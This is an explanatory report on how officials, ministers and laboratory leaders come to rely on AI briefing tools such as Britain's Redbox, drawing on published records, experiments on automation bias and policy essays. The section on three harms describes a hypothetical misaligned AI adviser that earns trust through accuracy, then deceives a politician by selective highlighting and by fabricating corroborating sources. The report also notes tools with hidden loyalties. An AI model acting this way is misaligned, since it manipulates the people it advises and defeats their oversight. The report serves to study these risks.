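# Decision-makers' dependence on AI briefing and analysis tools: how it can narrow, slant or manipulate their judgement

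## AI tools that brief decision-makers, and who uses them

AI sensemaking tools are systems that people use to find, select, summarise or weigh information in order to understand a situation and decide what to do. Most run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce answers word by word. Some are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Others are in-house tools that governments have built around the same models, usually so that staff can use them with sensitive documents.

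Officials use AI tools to condense long reports, compare options and draft advice for ministers. Researchers and the leaders of AI laboratories can use them in the same ways. All of these people, and the staff who brief them, count as decision-makers here because their judgement affects many others. A person depends on a tool if they no longer check its output or could not easily do without it. An official who checks every line a tool produces may still depend on it, because they could not meet their deadlines otherwise.

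A briefing determines which facts and options a busy decision-maker will consider. Staff have always made that selection themselves. When an AI tool makes part of it, some of the choices are hidden from both the decision-maker and the official who writes the brief.

### One request, followed through the tool

Suppose an official in Britain's Department for Business and Trade has to brief a minister on trade policy in one foreign market. She uploads a dozen documents (old briefings, minutes, a negotiating paper, some legal text) to the department's AI tool. She asks it to summarise the main barriers facing British exporters and recommend which one the minister should raise first.

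The official is imaginary, but the tool, Redbox, was real. It was named after the red cases in which British ministers carry their papers. In October 2025 the department (DBT) published a transparency record that describes the tool and covers a trial early that year.

Redbox first cut each document into passages. A small model from Amazon turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. The software also sorted each request by type (summary, search or chat) and processed it accordingly. The official's request is partly for a summary and partly for advice, so the sorting affects what she gets back.

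The next step matters most for the contents of the brief. Redbox compared the request with each passage by a measure called cosine similarity. For a request *q* and a passage *p*,

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but in an example with only two, a request (3, 4) and a passage (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same request and a passage (1, 0) score 3/5, or 0.6. The team set a cut-off of 0.65, which DBT calls high, so that only relevant material would reach the answer. That cut-off would keep the first passage and exclude the second.

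Similarity of meaning is a reasonable proxy for relevance, but it doesn't measure importance or truth. For example, one set of minutes might record that most of the exporters' complaints date from before a change in customs rules. If that passage scores only 0.6 because it never mentions barriers, the model that writes the summary does not receive it. The summary can then be entirely accurate but omit the one fact that would have changed the advice. A lower cut-off would include the passage, but also a lot of irrelevant text. DBT describes no way for the user to see which passages were excluded.

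Redbox could also draw on gov.uk, the government's website, and live searches of Wikipedia. On a disputed point of trade policy, a search of gov.uk will tend to return what the government has already said.

A single model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote all the answers. It is now several generations old, though the steps around it have aged less. In writing an answer, the tool determines the order of the points, the space each one gets, and whether a doubtful figure keeps its caveat. It can then make a recommendation. DBT says it did not design Redbox for tasks that need advanced reasoning, planning or decision-making, but this is only guidance to staff. The record mentions no block on such questions, and a language model asked for a ranking will normally give one. To rank the barriers, it has to weigh, for instance, the number of exporters affected against the chance of success in a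 negotiation. Nobody in the department chose those weights, and the answer might not state them.

DBT acknowledges that Redbox's outputs may shape decisions by "curating and presenting relevant data". It relies mainly on users to guard against this. Staff had to verify outputs and remained responsible for what they did with them, and Redbox cited the documents it had used. Training was "fairly minimal": an onboarding guide, webinars every other week, tips inside the tool and a channel to the developers. An official can use the citations to check that a document supports a sentence in the summary, but to find what the summary left out she would have to read the dozen documents, which is the work she was trying to avoid. People also tend to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

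The official then works the summary into a submission, the formal paper in which civil servants put a decision to a minister. Her manager shortens it, and a private secretary may add a covering note. By 2026 the department also had a tool for this stage. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, describe a Submissions Checker that tests a draft's clarity and evidence before it is sent up. One policy adviser praised it as "an independent pair of eyes". It is independent of the official, but may not be independent of a draft that a similar model helped to write. The two developers stress that an official who uses an AI summary in a submission is responsible for it, and they want AI-generated text clearly labelled. A minister who sees such a label on the final paper would learn that a tool was used, but not about the 0.65, the discarded minutes or the weights behind the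 ranking.

A tired official with twelve documents also skips passages, and her reasons for putting one barrier first may be no clearer than an AI tool's. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an interim study from a non-profit organisation in Germany and Switzerland, acknowledges that hidden bias in government advice is much older than chatbots. But a minister can ask the official what she left out and why, and a good official will remember. Her blind spots also affect only the briefs she works on, while those of a widely used tool turn up in every brief it helps to write.

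A second version of Redbox shows how much the hidden choices depend on design. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it for its own staff, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. Users chose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers put as little as possible between user and model, because elaborate built-in instructions had produced confusing answers in unusual cases. This version did not search the internet, so the person who uploaded the files selected most of the material.

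Some of the tool's processing was hidden from users. It converted every document to plain text, ignored images and did not follow links, and DSIT warned that headings, tables and footnotes could disappear. A trade paper could therefore lose the tariffs in its tables and the reservations in its footnotes. The choice of model also limited how much text the tool could process at once, to about 96,000 words for the OpenAI models, 150,000 for Claude 3 and 750,000 for Gemini, assuming that one token (the unit in which models process text) equals three quarters of a word. DSIT also listed as a risk that some staff ignored the document feature and used the chat like a search engine, which could give them less reliable answers than an ordinary web search.

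### Three ways the advice can do harm

Officials who use the same AI model can repeat its errors without anyone intending harm. If forty officials in ten departments ask it similar questions, a gap in its answer appears forty times. A minister who then hears the same thing from three departments will reasonably assume that each has looked into the matter and reached the same view. AlgorithmWatch argues that when officials prompt chatbots in similar ways, apparent consensus may only reflect the similar answers they received. This is a risk of monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same system or on systems that fail alike. Even if each answer is better than what the official would have written alone, the government as a whole may still be worse at noticing its mistakes.

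Imported slant is a consistent lean in what a tool selects, stresses or recommends. It may be unintended, or intended by a person who stands to gain from it. It can come from the text a company used to train its model, from the company's decisions about how the model should answer, or from someone who secretly built in a tendency to serve a person, firm or state (a hidden loyalty). It can also come from the user's question. In AlgorithmWatch's small tests, changing the politician named in a prompt sometimes reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence favoured.

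The remaining harm is that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could use its briefings to gain influence over a decision-maker. A forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right about nearly everything, including an infrastructure bill on which he ignored its advice, with serious consequences. The adviser then reports that a longtime human aide is working against him. The supporting think-tank report, the staff gossip and the angry letters from constituents all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the adviser gives him the weakest counterarguments available. It needs few outright lies, because it deceives him mostly by choosing what to highlight.

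The essay offers an argument and a scenario but no observed case. Its author assumes that the systems are trying to deceive, that different models collude and that nobody has taken precautions. Shared error and slant can occur without any of these conditions, with the tools officials have today.

The pattern of mistakes would also differ. Shared errors occur wherever the model is weak, regardless of who gains or loses by them. A slanted tool leans the same way on many questions, so a tester can detect the slant by asking enough of them. A misaligned adviser would have reason to be accurate on almost everything and to mislead only on the few matters that affect its aims. A long record of good advice would then be poor evidence of safety, and it would help the adviser mislead people because they would trust the adviser more.

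### How far governments have gone

International figures are broad and somewhat old. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* cites the organisation's 2023 index of digital government, in which 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy. The index covers AI of every kind, from fraud detection to chatbots, and has no data for the United States, Germany or Switzerland. Still, the figures suggest that governments used AI for office work before they used it for policy.

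The best-documented briefing tool is Redbox. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the original and published its code, from which the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) developed a separate version. In February 2025 DBT had about 200 people in its trial, of whom about 50 used the tool on a given day. DBT says it tracked what they did with it through a dashboard and a diary study. In the same month DSIT counted 2,000 users of the central version and 7,000 documents processed, with about 150 more users joining each week. By the summer, according to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week.

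That averages about five messages per user per week, which is occasional use and hardly dependence. But a few people may use the tool heavily, and a single message may contain a whole submission.

On 23 October 2025 the incubator announced that it was retiring Redbox, which had served more than 6,000 civil servants according to the incubator's *Insights* page. The developers attributed the decision to the arrival of commercial products, especially Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which had become free to many departments. In a letter reported in May 2026, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, gave Parliament much the same reason for closing a group of internal pilots that also included Parlex, a tool for searching decades of parliamentary debate. He described several of them as "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms" (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid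 ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). The department that ran Redbox has also been abolished. *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) responds to the abolition by arguing that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services; Giacomelli runs a company that sells in this market.

Civil servants continued to use AI for some of their reading. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was replacing its services with Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had agreed with OpenAI to equip 2,500 civil servants with ChatGPT Enterprise. The trade department kept its own version of the software and renamed it DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong explain that the department has moved from the blank chat box towards tools for particular jobs: the Submissions Checker; InvestLens, which extracts company intelligence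 from internal databases; and a Negotiation Planner, still in development, for finding precedents in trade talks.

The move to commercial products made it harder to write a record as detailed as the one that gives the 0.65 cut-off. Anyone could read Redbox's code, but the makers of the commercial assistants keep most of the workings of retrieval and ranking private. The central Redbox also let each user switch between three companies' models, which a contract with one supplier does not usually allow. Different departments have signed with different firms, so there is still some variety across Whitehall.

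One summarising tool, Consult, survived the closures. It sorts replies to public consultations into themes, so it influences much of what a minister learns about public opinion. When the Department for Work and Pensions used it on a reform of disability benefits, 125 reviewers examined over 85,000 responses. They took 19 seconds over each response and left the tool's themes unchanged in 73% of cases. The evaluation summarised in *Insights* found no evidence of bias. At that pace, reviewing every response once takes about 450 working hours, and few policy teams could work that fast by hand.

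The 73% may reflect a good tool or hurried reviewers, because someone who sees a suggested theme first may let it stand. An earlier test with the Scottish Government is more informative because expert reviewers went through each of more than 2,000 responses by hand for comparison. Consult made little difference to the overall ranking of themes, and the reviewers found signing off themes mentally demanding. In another trial, with some 800 responses about digital inclusion, the policy team could identify themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report.

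Elsewhere in Europe, information about these tools comes from scattered registers and press stories. Baden-Württemberg has a tool called F13, and Hamburg has one called LLMoin. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's openly available LLaMA model, and AlgorithmWatch found it mentioned in the Swiss press but not on official government websites. Some of these in-house tools can put their output straight into an official format such as a Cabinet note, which is convenient but also makes a machine's first draft look like a finished government paper.

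### What ministers say they do

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's federal minister for digital affairs, has described his use of AI in more detail than any other serving minister. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He speaks his unsorted ideas into the tool and asks it to put them in order and add two or three more. Then he thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times.

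AlgorithmWatch sent his ministry a freedom-of-information request for the prompts he had entered in his official capacity. The ministry replied that the minister had so far used no AI chatbots in his function as minister. That can be true even though he spends an hour a day ordering his ideas with a chatbot, if the ministry counts only use on official systems or treats a minister's thinking as private until it becomes a document. Either way, the reply is little evidence about the chatbot's influence, because he brings those ideas with him to the ministry. The chatbot also influences him at an earlier stage than a briefing does, since it suggests some of the ideas behind his later requests to officials.

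The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. When AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* appeared, a request to the office of the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had gone unanswered since January 2026. Merz has said publicly that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished at what it offered, "even down to specific wording". He did not say which tool it was, or whether any of the wording went into the bill.

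In Britain, the government released to the magazine *New Scientist* seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT while he was technology secretary. His requests for a definition of digital inclusion and for advice on podcasts to appear on were fairly harmless. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. That subject was within his brief, and the causes listed first in an answer may well be the ones that policy addresses first. The release does not show what he did with the answer. The government has since refused broader requests of this kind, calling them "vexatious".

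The most widely repeated claim about chatbots and high policy is that US officials used one to set the tariffs announced in April 2025. Outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced the published rates and noticed that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch calls the link "unprovable". The resemblance alone does not establish it, because an official could also have thought of such a simple formula without a chatbot.

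### Defence, laboratories and research

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He promised that leading models would "very soon" run on every unclassified and classified network in the department, and the military would open its data to them. OpenAI already held a $200m contract with the department, according to The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*.

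These statements are about access, not how often commanders base decisions on a model's summary. *Powerful misaligned AIs* cites them as evidence of rapid adoption, along with a senior army general's remark that he and "Chat" had become close. It also says that "large fractions" of political staffers use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates, but it gives no number, so this claim is weaker evidence than the rest.

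The leaders of AI laboratories can easily turn to their own company's product for advice. They can ask it to analyse experiments, including those that bear on whether the product itself is safe to release. An error the model makes about its successor could then pass into the successor. *Powerful misaligned AIs* discusses tabletop exercises in which players imagine AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The organiser thinks most participants underestimate how persuasive such systems would be. This is one person's impression of a game, but the scenario is relevant to decisions that laboratory leaders may face.

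Researchers on the same project can use AI very differently. For AlgorithmWatch's study of chatbots in government, Michele Loi used generative AI for research, for developing arguments and for writing, while his co-author, Oliver Marsh, used it only at the end, to look for problems and omissions. They discussed the framing at length, and Marsh had the last word when they disagreed. Few research teams publish this much about their methods, so a reader of an ordinary policy paper cannot know whether a model found the sources, framed the argument or only corrected the punctuation.

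### Suppliers and the cost of switching

An official's habits are only half of dependence. The other half is contractual, and there the recent British evidence points both ways.

In November 2026 Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organisation, reported that departments, councils and other public bodies had signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour came to power, at a total cost of over £500m, and another 42 with limited competition (*Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition*, 2026). The data, from a firm that sells procurement intelligence, cover AI of every kind, so the share spent on briefing tools is unknown. A contract without a tender can be lawful, but a tender obliges the buyer to look at alternatives, and a body that skips it may have little idea how it would manage with another supplier.

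Access to AI models can also change for reasons outside any contract. On 7 July 2026 a House of Commons committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, and later limits on OpenAI's, as signs that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* concluded that organisations need to know what happens to their work if the terms change. A ministry would need to know whether its staff could still produce a submission in the week after a model was withdrawn.

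The government has begun to pay for alternatives from British AI companies. On 2 December 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, named the first two winners of a scheme to buy from them, which the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen defence and save money. According to UA.News' *British startups win first £5.1m government AI contracts*, Arondite receives £3.1m for defence systems that let military personnel switch between suppliers' models without replacing the underlying technology. Doubleword receives £2m to halve, over 18 months, the cost of running models on national computing infrastructure. Its project, called His Majesty's Token Service, is to give departments access to leading models hosted in Britain. The whole programme is worth £180m, and the first two contracts come to about one hundredth of the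 sum that Good Law Project counted.

Redbox's developers had sought the same flexibility, writing in *Architecture* that they wanted to be able to swap the database, the document pipeline or the language model without rebuilding the rest. Being able to swap models protects a department if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws. It protects against shared error only if the replacement model fails on different questions.

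### Evidence that stays inside government

Public records show fairly well how briefing tools work and roughly how many people use them, but they contain almost nothing about what people ask. Kyle's seven questions are the main exception. AlgorithmWatch searched German and Swiss repositories of information requests for comparable releases and found none, so it had to guess what officials would type when writing its test prompts. Without real prompts, outsiders can't tell whether officials mostly use the tools to shorten speeches, as some Redbox users did, or to ask which option to choose, which carries a very different risk.

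Some of the missing evidence exists, because DBT kept a copy of every interaction with its version of Redbox in a secure store. Approved data scientists, evaluators and senior leaders could access it if they gave a valid reason. DSIT held the data from the central version for only 30 days and gave nobody access, including administrators. That rule protects civil servants who are thinking aloud, but it also means that if a brief from No 10 in the spring of 2025 turned out to be wrong, nobody could have checked two months later what output the tool had given the person who wrote the brief.

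## Why users stop checking, and when that is reasonable

An official who checks every sentence of an AI summary against the source documents loses much of the time the tool saved her. Many users check less as they get used to a tool, and this is often reasonable.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the probability that an answer contains an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays when

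*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the official with the dozen trade documents needs one hour to check the summary, and an error that reaches the minister takes twenty hours to put right. If the tool is right 80% of the time, skipping the check loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours on average, so she should check. If it is right 98% of the time, skipping the check loses 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 hours on average, which is less than the hour the check takes. The break-even point is 95%.

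This assumes that checking finds every error. If it finds only half of them, as may happen when many are omissions, the break-even point drops to 90%.

Some failures to check are careless. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up six cases takes minutes, and a false citation can damage a client's case and a lawyer's career, so checking would have been worthwhile even with a very accurate tool.

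The 98% case is more difficult. Suppose twenty of the thousand summaries contain an error. Nineteen of these errors lose twenty hours each, but the last concerns a concession in a treaty that will take years to reopen, and it loses 10,000 hours. The total loss is 10,380 hours, so checking all thousand summaries would have saved about ten times as many hours as it took. The official probably wouldn't learn this from experience. After 200 summaries, the chance that she has never met the 10,000-hour error is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. In that case she has seen only a few small mistakes and reasonably concluded that checking is a waste of time.

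She could check only the important questions. At 98% accuracy and one hour per check, a check is worth making whenever an error would be worse than losing 50 hours of work. This is a good rule if she can tell in advance which questions are important. She will usually recognise a treaty concession, but she may overlook a routine summary of old minutes that, six months later, turns out to be the only record of a promise to another government.

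The person who spends the hour checking also rarely bears the loss. If the government loses twenty hours to an error but the official loses only two of them, her expected loss at 80% accuracy is 0.4 hours. That is less than the hour a check takes, so she will skip a check the government would want her to make.

### When users do not know how good the tool is

The official has to guess *p*. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how people behave when they have to guess. They recruited 545 Americans online to read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed which contestant was honest in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their first answer or switch, with a chance of a $3 bonus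 for a correct final answer.

The AI's guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three out of five, which made it a poor, middling or fairly good adviser. About half of the participants learned how accurate their adviser was. Below, a "switch" means a participant replaced their own answer with a different one from the AI.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
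|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Participants who did not know the adviser's accuracy switched answers about equally often whether the adviser was good or bad. When asked how many of the adviser's five guesses were right, they typically said three, which was correct for the best adviser but far too high for the worst. With the worst adviser, their final answers were five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses. Participants who knew that the adviser was right only 20% of the time switched less, and their answers did not become less accurate.

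The evidence for disclosure is weaker than this comparison suggests. The two groups with the worst adviser finished at almost the same accuracy, and the uninformed group fell further mainly because it had started higher. Without help, people got only about 28% of the transcripts that fooled GPT-4 right, while random guessing would give 33%. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked smaller groups to estimate the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch, and this question alone changed how much people relied on the worst adviser.

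In the same data, participants lost more accuracy by relying too little on the AI than by relying on it too much. If they had always accepted the answers of the adviser that was right 60% of the time, they would have scored 60%, but they scored 46% to 48%, even when they knew how accurate it was. They thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, but got about 37% of those transcripts right. Overrating themselves lowered their scores by at least twelve points with the good adviser, more than twice the drop from overrating the AI with the bad one.

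### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement when the system is more reliable.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003 automated identification errors in the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

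*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject, which used a similar task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. Participants practised with feedback, then completed ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its advice was right.

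Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and found roughly that pattern. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The estimate for the highest scores is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice was often right. People who had done badly during practice switched more often than people with perfect practice scores, which is sensible if they doubted their own ability.

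Members of the public may not be a good guide to how professionals behave, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

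Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. The comparison group barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behaviour was reasonable under the checking calculation, because testing is evidence about *p*.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but they did not assign anyone to training at random. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The public survey also dates from 2022, so the two groups had seen different generations of AI. The result is encouraging about professionals, but it does not measure the effect of training.

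Training did not obviously make cadets better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rejections may reflect confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI.

The experiment tested only errors of commission. An official whose summary leaves out the crucial minutes risks an error of omission, and nothing on her screen would prompt her to question the summary. She also cannot check it by looking at a picture of a tail fin for seven seconds, as the cadets could. I expect officials with real briefs to miss more than the cadets did, though neither study measured this.

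### Pressures that build up

A good track record is the best reason to stop checking, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool has given 100 correct answers in a row, its true error rate could still be 3%, since a tool with that rate would do this about one time in twenty. At 3%, an hour of checking still saves time on average if an error would waste more than about 33 hours. This also assumes that the user checked all 100 answers. Someone who has stopped checking counts an answer as correct whenever nothing visibly goes wrong, so the record keeps improving without new evidence.

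Reliable tools may also make people worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The problem may therefore grow as AI improves, although total errors may still fall because the tool makes fewer of them.

The most obvious reason users stop checking is lack of time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more attention than people have, they tend to accept the output without verifying it. Sometimes this results from an organisation's staffing decisions rather than an individual's tiredness. The Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to combine sensor data and identify targets, allowed the 18th Airborne Corps to do with twenty people what had taken a staff of more than 2,000 during Operation Iraqi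 Freedom. Twenty people cannot redo the work of 2,000, however conscientious they are, so an organisation that reduces its staff this way also limits how much they can check.

Colleagues also influence whether users check. When managers treat an AI system as authoritative, staff come to think that checking its output is unnecessary. An official who spends an hour checking looks slow beside a colleague who does not, and if she asks him for a second opinion, he may consult the same tool. A brief that passes through an official, her manager and a private secretary seems to have been checked three times, but each of them may assume that another has read the source documents.

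Competition makes lost time matter more. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers may hand decisions to systems they know to be imperfect, because the United States, China and Russia are all trying to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a ministry that wants its paper to reach the prime minister first, or to an AI laboratory that expects a rival to release a model next week. For them a check takes an hour of work and may also lose them the lead, so *c* rises and fewer checks are worth doing.

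The last pressure is loss of skill. Someone who no longer reads trade documents becomes slower at reading them and less likely to notice what is odd. Suppose that after two years of summaries the official needs three hours for a check that used to take one. If a missed error loses her twenty hours, the accuracy above which checking is not worth her time falls from 95% to 85%, so it is rational to skip checks on a tool that is wrong one time in ten. Each decision to skip is reasonable, but it deprives her of practice and makes the next check slower.

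People have lost skills to machines before without much harm. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the calculator, which made people slower at mental arithmetic. That loss matters little because calculators are almost always right, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Language models are less reliable, and their users hand over reading, writing and judgement, the same abilities they need to evaluate the model's output.

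This argument is plausible, but the experiments above were too short to test it. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish their survey and the lie-detection sessions took 29 minutes on average, while skills fade over months or years. A direct test would give experienced policy staff a summary with a planted error before they start using an AI tool and again a year later, and compare their results with those of staff who work without the tool.

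Records of actual harm don't help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to identify which of 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents involved people relying on AI without adequate checks. The number of such reports has risen over the past decade, but their share of all reports has stayed fairly steady. This is consistent with people using AI much more often without becoming more careless.

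### The case for relying on AI advice

An unchecked AI summary should be compared with the advice a decision-maker would otherwise get. If one in ten summaries that an overworked official writes unaided contains a serious error, and only one in fifty of the tool's does, the unchecked AI summary is the safer choice.

Human advisers also have interests, as Lukas Finnveden argues in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks political and self-serving incentives already make people's beliefs much less accurate than existing knowledge would allow. An adviser with a career to protect may leave out an inconvenient finding, and a minister may hire advisers who agree with him. An AI tool has no career to protect, and researchers can test it in a way they can't test a human adviser, by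 running it a thousand times on the same question with different information to find out what changes its answer.

The potential gain from AI advice is largest for decisions about AI itself. Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover but many underestimate the danger. He writes that his estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's judgement, and he gives no model for it, but it explains why someone very worried about AI would want decision-makers to use AI advisers.

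*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes hypothetical AI advisers that map the likely consequences of policies for governments and companies. One such consequence could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, possibly beyond anyone's control. If present choices were likely to lead to an uncontrolled explosion, a competent and honest adviser would notice and warn against it, and decision-makers who had good reason to trust the adviser could act on the warning together.

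The argument holds only if the advisers are capable of strategic analysis without already being dangerous, and are reasonably well aligned with human aims. The essay lists ways it could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to train out a model's doubts about AI development. Advisers may tell users what they want to hear. Different groups may also consult different advisers, so that groups with cautious advisers slow down while the rest race ahead, even if every cautious adviser is right.

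If an AI's advice is good, the main obstacle to using it is lack of trust. Finnveden suggests that people will be more willing to adopt a truth-seeking method before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict. A government will find it harder to judge fairly whether AI advisers are reliable if it waits until one opposes its main policy.

### The dangers of waiting

A government could avoid dependence on AI tools by using them very little. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for Forethought about the American federal government, argues against this and gives three reasons to start early. AI will create problems too fast and too technical for a government working at its present speed. If companies and lobbyists use capable AI and the public bodies that oversee them do not, power will shift towards the companies. And a government that delays will eventually adopt AI in a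 hurry, probably during a crisis.

The last reason bears most directly on checking. An agency that adopts tools gradually can learn where they fail, train staff and build its own tests while the stakes are low, whereas one that adopts them after a disaster will skip much of that. By then the systems will be more capable, so their failures may be more serious, and a more concentrated market may leave the government less able to bargain with suppliers. On this view, accepting some dependence early could help an agency avoid a more dangerous kind later.

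Vaintrob acknowledges that adopting AI quickly carries risks. She warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could influence what they do, that unreliable systems could cause serious failures, and that other countries could respond by accelerating their own programmes. Even steady adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks. She also argues that clumsy safeguards do harm, because agencies drop burdensome rules when they are short of capacity, as in a crisis, when they need the rules most. They would probably drop a requirement to verify every AI-written sentence by hand.

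The US government's adoption of AI has since accelerated. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies reported 69% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, though nearly 60% of those whose status was known had not got beyond a pilot. Safeguards have not kept up, and more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks.

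The definition of high-impact also affects whether the stricter rules cover advisory tools. In 2024 these rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the 2025 rules cover systems whose output is the principal basis for an outcome. A briefing tool can significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis, since an official and a minister always stand between the tool and the decision. Agencies downgraded 32 uses between the two years, and gave this as the reason in more than half of the cases.

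The order in which parts of government adopt AI also matters. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that checks on military, intelligence, surveillance and policing powers are already weak, and that AI could weaken them further by replacing people who might refuse an unlawful order. The argument for early adoption is stronger for a regulator that has to understand AI companies than for a force that already operates largely out of public view.

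### Where feedback is slow

The most serious objection to hoping for wise AI advice is that AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure. A computer program passes its tests or fails them, and a developer can train a model on thousands of such results a minute. Advice to a minister about which trade barrier to raise first can't be tested this way, because the outcome may take years, other events will affect it, and nobody will see what would have happened if the minister had chosen differently.

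Finnveden, who wants better AI advice, describes much of this difference. Building technology usually offers better feedback than forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy do. It is also easier to model precisely, divides more neatly into specialised parts and is less political. He adds that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. An AI adviser whose training rewards users' approval could therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

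A comment under *Good AI Epistemics* attributes the gap to the amount of data available. Current training methods learn much less from each example than people do, so they need enormous numbers of examples. This works for games, mathematics and coding, but AI lags in philosophy and long-term strategy, where data is scarce. The commenter adds that if good advice in these fields requires AI that learns as efficiently as people, the research needed to build a trustworthy adviser could also speed up the general AI progress that the adviser was meant to warn about.

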